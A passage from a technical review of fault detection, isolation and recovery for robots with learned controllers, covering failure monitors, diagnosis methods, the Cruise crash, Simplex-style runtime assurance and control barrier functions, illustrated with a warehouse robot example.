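With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor identified the correct phase 93 per cent of the time but was worse than Robometer at detecting failures. Recognising normal progress evidently takes fewer examples than recognising failure. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google DeepMind model from July 2026, reached only 32.5 per cent with a few labelled examples in the prompt and no further training. On this test, a strong general model is not yet a substitute for a trained monitor. All four test tasks were also in the labelled training data, so the results do not show performance on unseen tasks.

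The team also used RoboMonitor to trigger prepared recovery routines while the robot worked, which few of these studies do. In 40 real reel-packing trials, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15 and completed 35 trials. In 40 simulated sorting trials, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11 and completed 39 trials. Neither set had any false recoveries, but 40 real trials without one are still compatible with a true rate of about 7 per cent.

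*RAFAIL* (2026) uses a VLM in advance to label successful demonstrations with the robot's progress and the object relations that matter at each point. A separate detector learns from these labels, so the VLM does not have to run during the task.

### Late alarms

Published detection times are hard to compare because papers treat missed failures differently. Suppose a monitor catches half of all failures, each after 20 per cent of the time limit. Römer and colleagues leave out missed failures, so the average detection time is 0.2. *SAFE* counts each miss as 1, which gives 0.6. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the detection time of a missed failure as infinite, so there is no finite average.

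All three measure from the start of the run. For FDIR, the more useful quantity is the interval between the alarm and a specified failure event, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls lead time. A detector can have a good detection time but no lead time, and its alarm still counts as a correct detection. In one of FAIL-Detect's simulated examples, such an alarm came when the nut slipped from the gripper, and in another when both arms dropped a hammer. In SAFE's real-robot examples, it came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped.

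If the warehouse robot drops a box from 1 m, the box reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds. Even a monitor as fast as RoboMonitor would detect the drop too late, because the arm can't catch a falling box. The monitor has to raise the alarm while the grip is failing, before the box falls, when the robot could still lower it or move away from people.

Only a minority of alarms seem to come before the failure starts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compared the timing of alarms in two sets of LIBERO tasks with when the simulator registered the start of the failure. Only 7 to 21 per cent of the main monitor's alarms came before that point. A simpler version gave 29 to 38 per cent of its alarms before then, but some of those may have been false alarms on runs that happened to fail later.

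Some monitors detect failures later than a simple timer would. In the nut-on-peg task, successful runs took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Xu and colleagues found that STAC raised its alarms after 352 steps on average. A timer set to 211 steps, three standard deviations above the average successful run, would have been quicker and needs no model. An alarm threshold that varied over the run reduced STAC's average to 119 steps. Engineers should therefore include a timer among the baselines when they evaluate a monitor.

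### Whether acting on the alarm helps

An early alarm is only useful if the robot has a response that works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this in simulation by saving the state of the robot and policy at regular intervals, restoring each state, and trying different responses from it. They examined 66 failed runs of one VLA. In 14 of them, carrying on from at least one saved state would probably have succeeded at least half the time. When the robot could also make a scripted retreat before trying again, the number rose to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response met this standard from any saved state, so the robot could only stop and start over.

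Stopping and starting over costs time, and false alarms cause it too. If a share *p* of runs fail and the monitor catches a share *d* of them, acting on the alarms saves time overall only if the false alarm rate stays below

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *dS*/*W*

where *S* is the average time saved on each failure caught and *W* is the time lost to each false alarm. For example, suppose 5 per cent of the warehouse robot's deliveries fail, a perfect detector saves 30 seconds on each, and a false alarm costs 60 seconds. The limit is then 0.05/0.95 × 0.5, or about 2.6 per cent. If FIPER caught 91 per cent of failures and falsely flagged 35 per cent of successes here too, using it would save time only if more than about 43 per cent of deliveries failed.

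In the simulated tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could tolerate a false alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on the usual accuracy and timing measures, but in all 15 comparisons, acting on their alarms was no better overall than never intervening.

This calculation includes time and resets but not injury or damage. If a dropped box could hit someone, catching the failure is worth far more than 30 seconds, and a high false alarm rate may be acceptable. A detector that isn't worth using at an empty shelf may therefore be worth using next to a packing station.

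The test labels also leave out harm, because nearly all these experiments count a run as a success if the robot completes the task within the time limit. A robot that brushes past a worker while delivering its box would count as a success, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn to treat that behaviour as normal. Most of the tests also involve short tasks by an arm at a table, with no people moving nearby. The warehouse robot drives for hours among people while its arm holds boxes of different weights, so these studies offer little evidence about how well such monitors would work on it.

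## Isolating the cause

A single alarm is enough for a robot to brake. Before the robot can continue, the software or a technician has to identify which part to stop using, and one alarm is rarely enough to do this. Isolation therefore combines several alarms with the results of checks that raised no alarm.

### Fault signatures

The simplest method is a table of **fault signatures**, which records the residuals that each fault should push over their thresholds. Suppose the warehouse robot computes three residuals. *r*₁ compares the left wheel's speed, as estimated from its motor, with the left encoder. *r*₂ does the same on the right. *r*₃ compares the rate of turn implied by the two encoders with the gyroscope. A 1 means that the residual exceeds its threshold:

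| Fault | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *r*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left encoder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left encoder's cable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right encoder | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gyroscope | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left motor's current sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left wheel slips on its shaft | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If *r*₁ and *r*₃ exceed their thresholds and *r*₂ does not, the fault is in the left encoder or its cable. The residuals cannot separate these two because they have the same signature, but this is the harmless ambiguity described in the first section. The ambiguity between the last two rows is more serious, because the robot can ignore a bad current sensor but should not drive on a slipping wheel. Another residual would separate these two faults only if they affected it differently. The rule for locating a contact with the momentum observer is also a table of this kind, with one residual per joint.

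Small faults can produce the wrong signature. If the left encoder reads 0.35 m/s low, *r*₁ exceeds its threshold of 0.3 m/s. But if *r*₃ exceeds its threshold only when the error reaches 0.4 m/s, the pattern is 1, 0, 0, and the software will attribute the fault to the current sensor or the wheel and keep using the bad encoder. Two faults at once can produce a pattern that is missing from the table. If both encoders lose the same share of pulses while the robot drives straight, the errors cancel in *r*₃ and the pattern is 1, 1, 0.

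### Diagnosis from conflicts

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) presents a method that handles several faults at once. It needs only observations and a description of how the parts behave when healthy, not a list of the ways they can fail, which makes it attractive for learned components.

Suppose a robot estimates its position in three ways. A learned network recognises places in camera images (C), software matches laser scans to a map (L), and wheel odometry adds up encoder pulses (O). Healthy estimates agree to within 20 cm. In one aisle, L and O agree, but C differs from both by 2 m.

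C and L cannot both be healthy, so {C, L} is a **conflict**, meaning a set of components that cannot all be working normally given the observations. {C, O} is another. A diagnosis has to include at least one member of every conflict and nothing superfluous, which leaves two:

- {C}: the camera estimate is wrong
- {L, O}: the laser and odometry estimates are both wrong

{C, L} also covers both conflicts, but L is unnecessary because C covers both on its own. Reiter's principle of parsimony removes such unnecessary members. It does not rank diagnoses by size, so {L, O} remains as valid as {C}. Choosing the camera requires the further assumption that only one component has failed.

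Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds binary digits. For one set of inputs, both outputs are wrong, and three diagnoses fit: one particular gate is faulty, or both gates in either of two pairs are. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) notes that there are often many competing diagnoses.

Probabilities can justify the single-fault assumption. If each estimate is wrong at one position in 1,000, independently of the others, {C} has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and {L, O} of 1 in 1,000,000. L and O would also have to be wrong by the same amount. But their errors may not be independent, because the software may start its laser matching from the odometry estimate. If the wheels slip in an aisle of identical racks, the laser scan can then be matched to the wrong rack, so that L and O agree on a false position. If that happens at one position in 2,000, the odds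 that the camera is at fault fall from 1,000:1 to 2:1.

The method also depends on a complete description of the machine. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, considered diagnosis largely solved for simple, static devices. They identified problems with devices that change over time, are complicated, or have components that fail in ways the diagnostic program does not cover. For example, the robot's camera and laser may share a bracket, which a description listing only C, L and O omits. If a forklift bends the bracket, both estimates can shift together, and under the single-fault assumption the method then identifies the healthy odometry as faulty.

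### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

In 1999, the probe Deep Space 1 carried Livingstone, a model-based diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center. Livingstone compared a model of the spacecraft with the commands sent to it and the resulting observations. It was the diagnostic part of Remote Agent, software that controlled the probe in an experiment that began in the week of 17 May, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

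Engineers simulated several failures during the experiment. In two of them, Remote Agent had to determine whether a device or a sensor was faulty, a problem that one of the mission's engineers compared to a car's engine warning light. SpaceDaily reported that it got both right. Remote Agent also detected a thruster stuck in the "off" position and switched to another set of thrusters.

The flown version tracked only one hypothesis about the spacecraft's state. According to Tech Briefs, its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several. In the warehouse example, tracking several would mean keeping {L, O} as a possibility in case later measurements agree with the camera.

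Newer systems still use this approach alongside learned components. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes control software for a lander on an icy moon. The team tested it on a lander and robot arm at JPL. Language models help interpret the surroundings and choose where to take samples, but a model-based program called MONSID isolates faults.

### Finding the faulty perception module

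In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) extend conflict-based diagnosis to the perception software of self-driving cars. They count a network's wrong output as a fault. Their diagnostic tests compare two outputs, such as the obstacles that the lidar and camera detectors report. One of their algorithms then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains which tests failed.

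They also adapt a result from research on multiprocessor computers that gives the number of simultaneous faults the tests can always identify. It assumes that each test covers two possible faults and gives the correct result unless both are present, in which case it can pass or fail. With *N* possible faults, the tests can identify any combination of up to κ faults if:

- κ is at most (*N* − 1)/2
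- at least κ tests cover each fault
- for every whole number *q* from 0 to κ − 1, every group of *N* − 2κ + *q* faults shares tests with more than *q* faults outside the group

The warehouse robot has three position estimates and can compare every pair, so *N* = 3 and κ = 1. It can identify one faulty estimate but not two. To identify any two, it would need at least five estimates, even if it compared every pair. Five would not guarantee this if they shared training data or a starting point, because more than two could fail together.

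Antonante and colleagues tested their methods on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The system had camera, lidar and radar detectors and a module that fused their outputs. The team defined 16 possible faults and 18 tests. If all the tests were perfect, they could identify any five simultaneous faults. That number falls to three under the assumption above, and to zero if a test can also pass when only one of its two faults is present.

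That last case is realistic because the test for missed obstacles compares the number of obstacles in two lists. If a camera detector misses a pedestrian but reports a nonexistent object elsewhere, the counts match and the test passes.

The team therefore also used a factor graph, a probabilistic model that learns from data how reliable each test is and then finds the most likely combination of faults. They compared it with the smallest-set method and two simple rules. The table gives the percentage of possible faults that each method correctly identified as present or absent. Faults in outputs include a missing obstacle, and faults in modules are the underlying problems in the detectors and the fusion software.

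| Method | All faults | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Blame the less reliable source in each failed test | 92.4 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1 | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Blame both sources in each failed test | 84.9 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The factor graph's lead over a fixed ranking of the sensors is small, and the ranking did better on modules. The test set also had only 165 samples. The high percentages partly reflect how often faults were absent, since Antonante and colleagues report that the factor graph found only 67 per cent of the faults that were present.

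The factor graph was also worse than the simple rules at detecting whether anything was wrong (77 per cent accuracy compared with 89 per cent), because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. An FDIR loop could therefore raise the alarm as soon as any test fails and use the factor graph only to isolate the fault.

Comparing outputs over time adds tests. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) argues that this could greatly increase the number of identifiable faults. In the later Apollo experiments, however, the factor graph's overall accuracy rose only from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent, and the smallest-set method did slightly worse.

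In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor identified the camera's error 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then disappeared for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both missed it, so there was no conflict between detectors to diagnose.

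### A learned diagnoser with its own monitor

A network can learn to identify the faulty part instead of reasoning from a model. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a simulated BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle with six thrusters. The network used the control commands and the thrusters' rotation speeds to identify which thruster was degraded and roughly by how much, so that the controller could redistribute the work among the thrusters.

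A network always gives some answer, so the team added an assurance monitor based on conformal prediction, the method that earlier set alarm limits from recorded scores. For each possible diagnosis, it computes the share of recorded examples that look at least as unusual as the new data would under that diagnosis. In the usual definitions, **credibility** is the largest of these shares, and **confidence** is 1 minus the second largest. With two possible diagnoses, the values might be:

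| Situation | Share for thruster 3 | Share for thruster 4 | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Two diagnoses fit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Neither fits | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

The second row resembles an ambiguity group, and the third suggests a fault unlike any in the recorded data. Checking only for high confidence would miss the problem in the third row. A separate evaluator accepts or rejects each diagnosis, and engineers can adjust its thresholds to balance the number of accepted diagnoses against the risk of accepting a wrong one. If the evaluator accepts a fault diagnosis, the vehicle redistributes its thrust.

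Stojcsics and colleagues evaluated the system in more than 400 simulated runs and left transfer to a real vehicle for later research. The design is still useful because it allows the answer "unknown". But its limit is set from recorded examples, so new conditions such as a different payload or a strong current could make healthy thrusters look unusual.

### Moving to find the fault

If several diagnoses fit the data, the robot can act to obtain measurements that distinguish between them, which is called **active isolation**. The action helps only if the remaining diagnoses predict different results for it.

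A faulty current sensor and a slipping wheel had the same signature. To help distinguish them, the robot can stop and cut power to the motor, so that the true current is zero. If the sensor still reads 2 amperes, it is faulty. If it reads zero, the wheel becomes the more likely cause, although the sensor might still have an error that grows with the current.

The three position estimates need a different test. The robot could drive slowly to the end of the aisle, where the racks no longer look identical and the laser match can find the true position. At 0.3 m/s, it needs about 2 cm to stop. But this motion is safe only if the robot can still measure its distance to obstacles under every remaining diagnosis. A wrong match to the map would not affect those measurements, but a broken scanner would, so the robot must rule out a broken scanner before it moves.

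Touma and colleagues describe a spacecraft planner that automatically selects actions to distinguish between ambiguous actuator and sensor faults while limiting collision risk. In tests on a free-floating spacecraft simulator, it isolated faults faster and avoided collisions more reliably than methods that waited passively or chose actions greedily.

Because such tests take time, active isolation is most useful after the robot has stopped, when the question is whether it can resume work.

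### Language models that explain failures

Signature tables and formal models cover only the parts that engineers have described. Language models can read logs, source code and manuals, which makes them useful for isolating faults in how a robot's software and hardware fit together.

*SPINE* (Ham, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to repair two-armed robots that people control remotely. Its example of an ambiguous symptom is a missing camera image, which may result from a wrong device number in the settings, an incompatible driver or a loose cable. If the device number is wrong and the cable is loose, fixing only one will not restore the image, and a technician who assumes a single fault may wrongly rule out a necessary repair.

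SPINE sends four agents to examine the error messages, software settings, visible hardware and readiness check results. These agents cannot change anything. A main agent compares their reports, then edits the software or asks the operator to do one physical step, such as reconnecting a cable. SPINE treats the fault as fixed only when the whole remote-control system runs and no check fails after the latest repair. This requirement matters because a language model can give a convincing but wrong explanation.

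The team introduced known faults in 12 scenarios on two robots. Novices using SPINE resolved all the faults. Operators using the AI coding agent Claude Code, with the same language model but without SPINE's procedure, resolved 76 per cent on one robot and 99 per cent on the other. SPINE also reduced average repair time by 30 and 38 per cent.

The researchers chose faults that stop a robot from starting up, so these results don't show that a language model can explain why a learned policy dropped a box. Even for start-up faults, a successful run shows that the repairs worked, but not which were necessary. The final run also lasts only 10 seconds by default, so it could miss an intermittent fault like the cracked solder joint.

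### Blame in a chain of skills

In long tasks, one error often causes the next, so a diagnosis needs a rule for choosing which one to treat as the cause. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated household robot in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. The robot's planner gives short instructions to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLA completed 80 per cent of individual skills, but the whole system completed only 19 per cent of tasks that combined 2 to 15 steps and required the robot to move around.

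The number of steps alone could explain much of this drop. If seven independent steps each succeed 80 per cent of the time, all seven will succeed in only 21 per cent of attempts. To find out where the failures began, Wang and colleagues examined the 81 failures in 100 runs. They ignored any error from which the robot recovered within its next three attempts at replanning, and attributed each failure to the earliest remaining error that prevented the robot from completing the task. For example, if the robot never picked up an object, they attributed the failure to the grasp rather than to the later attempt to put the object down.

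By this rule, 21.0 per cent of failures began with planning, 25.9 per cent with driving or positioning the base, and 53.1 per cent with manipulation. In some of the positioning failures, the robot reached the right place in the room but stopped in a pose that made the next movement difficult or impossible.

An AI coding agent, Codex, proposed the labels in three independent passes, and people checked them. On a sample of 30 failures, three reviewers all agreed on 26. The reviewers had video, planner records and the simulator's exact object positions, which a robot at work would not have. Their high agreement also shows only that people can apply the rule consistently, not that the rule finds a unique cause. A base position too far away for one arm policy might be harmless for a better one, so a reviewer could reasonably blame either the position or the policy.

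Wang and colleagues then kept the VLA unchanged and added help at each stage, such as a memory of earlier images and small corrections to the positions of the base and gripper. Success rose from 19 to 47 per cent, and from 5 to 13 of 20 trials on a real robot. These gains are better evidence than the labels alone that the diagnosis was useful, and they show that engineers can sometimes correct a manipulation failure without changing the policy that produced it.

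### Blame inside one network

Wang and colleagues could attribute failures to particular stages of their system because the stages pass each other values that people can interpret. A reviewer can check whether the planner chose the right object or whether the base stopped within reach of it. An end-to-end network, by contrast, turns images directly into movements, and nobody has specified what the values between its layers should be.

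Reiter's method needs a description of each component's normal behaviour, and the individual weights and layers of a neural network have none. Suppose a network with two weights computes *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x*, where both weights are 2 and the input *x* is 1. The output is 4, but the correct answer is 6. Changing either weight to 3 fixes the error. Measuring the intermediate value, *w*₁*x* = 2, does not show which weight is wrong, because there is no correct value to compare it with. In a large network, a great many combinations of changes would correct one wrong movement, and many of them would make other movements worse.

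Engineers can still treat the whole network as one component and compare its output with other sources. They can also change the input and see how the output changes. If the robot's network misses a worker in low sun but detects the same worker after an engineer edits out the glare, the glare contributed to the error. This test identifies a triggering condition, which helps engineers choose training data or operating limits, but it does not locate a defective part of the network.

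Designers can make the network output intermediate results too, such as the positions of people and boxes. A monitor can check these against the laser scanner. However, even if the network outputs a worker's position correctly, it may not have used that position to compute the arm's movement.

### The Cruise crash

A wrong diagnosis can make a fault response more dangerous than doing nothing. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m.

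Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software was programmed to respond to side impacts by leaving the traffic lane, a common safe state for road vehicles. Exponent also found that the woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her.

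Detection had therefore worked, and the car carried out the response assigned to its diagnosis. The error was acting on that diagnosis while a person might still be under the car. Staying put would have prevented the dragging, though it would have blocked a lane if the collision had been a minor side impact. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the following month and changed the software so they would stay put after a similar crash.

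## Switching to a backup controller without a diagnosis

The Cruise car chose its manoeuvre based on a wrong diagnosis. Engineers can avoid this risk by leaving out isolation. In such a design, a learned controller runs the machine while a monitor predicts whether the machine could soon enter a state from which it can't be rescued. A simpler, verified backup controller takes over before that happens. As long as the monitor's measurements are right, the design works the same way whether the danger comes from a bad network output, a software bug or an intruder.

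### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, the **Simplex architecture**, in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for safe robots, summarise its three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe
- a safe controller, which engineers have verified and which usually performs less well
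- a decision module, which checks the machine's state at regular intervals and selects the controller whose commands reach the motors

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term **runtime assurance** for a family of designs that includes Simplex. In each, a safety mechanism between the main controller and the machine changes commands only when safety requires it.

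The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On the F-16, the system always uses this manoeuvre, so it doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented.

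Hobbs and colleagues point out a practical advantage for learned controllers. The safety mechanism doesn't become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again when the main controller changes.

### The switching rule

A monitor that waits until the machine breaks a safety rule acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in an allowed state because it has not hit the wall, but it is not safe because it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup before any command the learned controller is allowed to give could put the machine in a state where the backup cannot keep it safe.

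For the warehouse robot, the backup can be the brakes, which need 1 m to stop it from 2 m/s. Before they start to work, the robot travels on for a short time. The sensor reading takes 0.05 s to arrive and the brake mechanism takes 0.15 s, as in the first section. If the monitor runs every 0.05 s, the software adds up to 0.1 s, because the danger can arise just after one check and the backup may need another full period before it runs. Desai and colleagues likewise have their monitor look two periods ahead. The total delay is 0.3 s, and the limit is

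2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.6 m

When the robot is at full speed, the brakes must take over before an obstacle is closer than 1.6 m. The loop in the first section would need 2.9 m because its steps, including the comparison with the gyroscope, took 0.95 s.

Allowing for "any command" matters more at lower speeds. When the robot is moving at 1 m/s, the distance travelled during the delay and the braking distance at that speed add up to 0.55 m. But if the policy can accelerate the robot at 1 m/s² during the delay, the robot could be moving at 1.3 m/s when the brakes engage, and the correct limit is 0.77 m.

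With this worst-case reasoning, engineers need to know the range of commands the learned controller can give, but not how it chooses among them. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes brake when the controller was about to turn away anyway.

The limit of 1.6 m also assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.95 m during the 0.3 s of delay and the 1 s of braking, which raises the limit to 3.55 m. With that limit, the robot stops just in front of the person, so a real design would add a margin.

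The braking formula gives the robot's safe region in advance, but engineers often cannot calculate such a region for a machine with many moving parts. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state the next command would produce. It accepts the command only if the simulated run breaks no rule and ends in a state the backup can hold, such as standing still in a safe place. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

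With this method, even the backup controller can be unverified. A neural network can propose an escape route, and the monitor checks it. If the next proposal fails the check, the machine follows the last route that passed.

### Altering the command

A robot that only ever intervenes with full braking wears out its brakes and may throw a box off its gripper. A **command filter** instead replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. In the usual form, it finds the command *u* that minimises

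‖*u* − *u*_des‖²

where *u*_des is the command the learned controller wants, subject to conditions that keep the machine in its safe region.

For the warehouse robot, let *d* be the distance to a stationary obstacle and *v* the speed. Ignoring the delay, the distance left over after an emergency stop is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/4

The robot is safe as long as *h* is not negative. A common condition, which makes *h* a **control barrier function**, limits how quickly the robot may use up this spare distance:

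*ḣ* ≥ −γ*h*

The robot may use it up quickly while it has plenty, but must stop using it when none is left. The distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *u*, so *ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/2, and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ −2 + 2γ*h*/*v*

The table shows the result for γ = 1 per second when the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the policy commands it to keep that speed (*u*_des = 0). The last column shows a Simplex switch, also without delay. Accelerations are in m/s².

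| Distance to obstacle | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after filtering | Command with a Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 m | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The filter starts to slow the robot at 3 m and brakes harder as the obstacle gets closer, but inside the safe region it never commands more braking than the brakes can deliver. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later. With γ = 4, it does nothing until 1.5 m and then has to brake much more abruptly.

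Filters need more computation than a switch because they use the derivatives of the machine's equations of motion. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) presents a closed-form solution for filters built around a backup manoeuvre, which can replace a numerical search at every step. A filter also selects the safe command closest to the original one without regard to the task, so a change that makes an arm movement safe may also make the arm miss the box.

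### Returning control

After a takeover, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. The simplest is to do so as soon as the robot passes the check again, but this can cause rapid switching. Suppose the actual delay is 0.2 s instead of the 0.3 s that the check allows for. The brakes would then stop the robot with 0.2 m to spare, and it would pass the check once it had slowed to about 0.3 m/s. If the learned controller then sped up, the monitor would have to brake again almost at once, and the robot would judder towards the obstacle.

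Desai and colleagues return control to the learned controller only when the machine is in a second, stricter region, where no command could take it out of its safe region within two monitoring periods. This guarantees that the learned controller stays in charge for at least one period. For the warehouse robot, one period is only 0.05 s, so the robot is safe but can still judder. Its designers should make the second region smaller, for instance by requiring 3 m of clear floor before the learned controller resumes.

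One of Desai's drone monitors has a much wider gap between its two limits. It starts a landing when two more periods of maximum battery use would leave too little charge to land. It returns control only when the battery is more than 85 per cent charged.

The backup must also be able to bring the machine to a state from which the main controller can take over again. If a pallet blocks the aisle, a backup that can only brake will leave the robot standing in front of it indefinitely. The backup would have to reverse, or the robot would have to call a technician. Some designs require a supervised reset after every takeover, while Auto GCAS gives control back as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

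### Results from drones and fighter jets

Desai and colleagues tested their framework on a drone that patrols a model city. Flying between four points took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds when the monitor switched between them. Using the advanced controller alone could lead to collisions.

In 104 hours of simulated flight, a backup controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, while the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times. In each crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the backup in time. If these crashes are in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, the backup failed in almost a quarter of emergencies. The team believes that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program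 runs, would prevent such crashes. Their safety proof assumes that programs run on time, so the crashes don't contradict it, but they show that safety depends heavily on timing, which has nothing to do with the learned part.

The test conditions were also easier than those in a warehouse. All obstacles were stationary and known in advance, there was no wind, and the team assumed that the drone's estimate of its state was accurate. The team also flew real drones, but the takeover and crash figures come from simulation. The main advanced controller in these tests was a standard autopilot. In a separate experiment, the team flew a learned controller without a backup, and it sometimes strayed dangerously from a figure-of-eight course.

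F-16s have used Auto GCAS since 2014, but with human pilots, so neither case provides field results for a learned controller. Auto GCAS does show what makes people accept a system that can overrule them. Its developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

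To avoid nuisance interventions, the developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much time was left, when the pilots pulled up, before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An intervention with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

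Auto GCAS removes the need to diagnose the main controller, but its own inputs still need checking. If its navigation data were wrong, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not act when a system it depends on has failed.

### How much to trust the learned part

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialize in dependable software, think engineers should trust learned components as little as possible. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they start from the principles of classical assurance, which require a nearly complete understanding of critical parts. They consider this infeasible for learned components and would guard them with simpler systems that engineers do understand. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention is moving from the "safe use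 of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think is needed.

Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a neural network meets this target would take more than 100,000 years of flight without a failure. A small, verified backup is much easier to analyse than the network.

The opposing position is that engineers must make the learned part trustworthy, because the monitor usually depends on learned perception too. Suppose a worker is crouching 1.5 m in front of the robot and the nearest rack is 6 m away. If the monitor gets its distances from a network that misses the worker, it will use 6 m and let the robot drive on. The robot will then hit the worker even if the switching rule and the brakes are flawless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central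 to AI Assurance* that a self-driving car calculates its behaviour from a model of the world built by learned perception, and that, in their view, nobody can assure the model's accuracy.

However, this objection applies to the perception that the monitor uses, not to the policy that chooses movements. If a laser scanner gives the monitor all the data it needs, there is a strong case for distrusting the learned components. If the safety rule depends on recognising people, engineers have to make the perception network reliable, however good the backup is, but they can still leave the policy untrusted. If the policy and the monitor share a perception network, a single error in it can cause both to make wrong decisions.

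The policy's quality matters even when the monitor is independent, because backups can fail. Roughly,

failures per day = takeovers per day × probability that a takeover fails

If each robot needs 10 takeovers a day and one takeover in 100,000 fails, a fleet of 1,000 robots will have a failure about every 10 days. Improving the policy so that it needs only one takeover a day reduces the failure rate as much as making the backup ten times more reliable. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

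*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on discussions at an AI conference, argues that testing, verification and runtime assurance are each not enough alone. It considers fallbacks essential because real conditions may violate a design's assumptions, and suggests that machines should monitor whether those assumptions still hold. In the warehouse, this could mean checking that the floor is dry enough for the brakes to achieve 2 m/s², since the 1.6 m limit would be too short on a wet floor.

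NVIDIA says that Halos for Robotics, its commercial safety platform announced in 2026, can run safety functions such as the monitor on a part of the chip that has its own power and clock and is physically isolated from the main computer. The company says cameras around the site can also extend what the robot perceives. For example, a ceiling camera might see a worker hidden from the robot by a pallet. But the software that interprets the camera's images also uses AI, so this wider view still depends on learned perception.

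### Checking actions before execution

Some proposals from 2026 widen the monitor's task from keeping a machine inside a physical safe region to approving each action that an AI model suggests. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review by Barak Or, chief executive of STATE16, calls this runtime action authorization. It defines a silent failure as the system authorising an action that is unacceptable in the true state of the world, or for which it has too little evidence. The machine keeps running and reports no error.

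His example is a warehouse robot that has been told to go to a pallet. It moves at 1.2 m/s, reacts after 0.25 s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

Suppose a robot is told to go to a pallet, but something blocks part of its view and it can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. An out-of-date map may show the aisle as free, a filter for harmful instructions will pass the command because going to a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller will pass it because the speed is normal. The robot therefore also needs to check whether its information about the aisle is good enough for this action. In this case, the check should block or change the command, or switch to a fallback.

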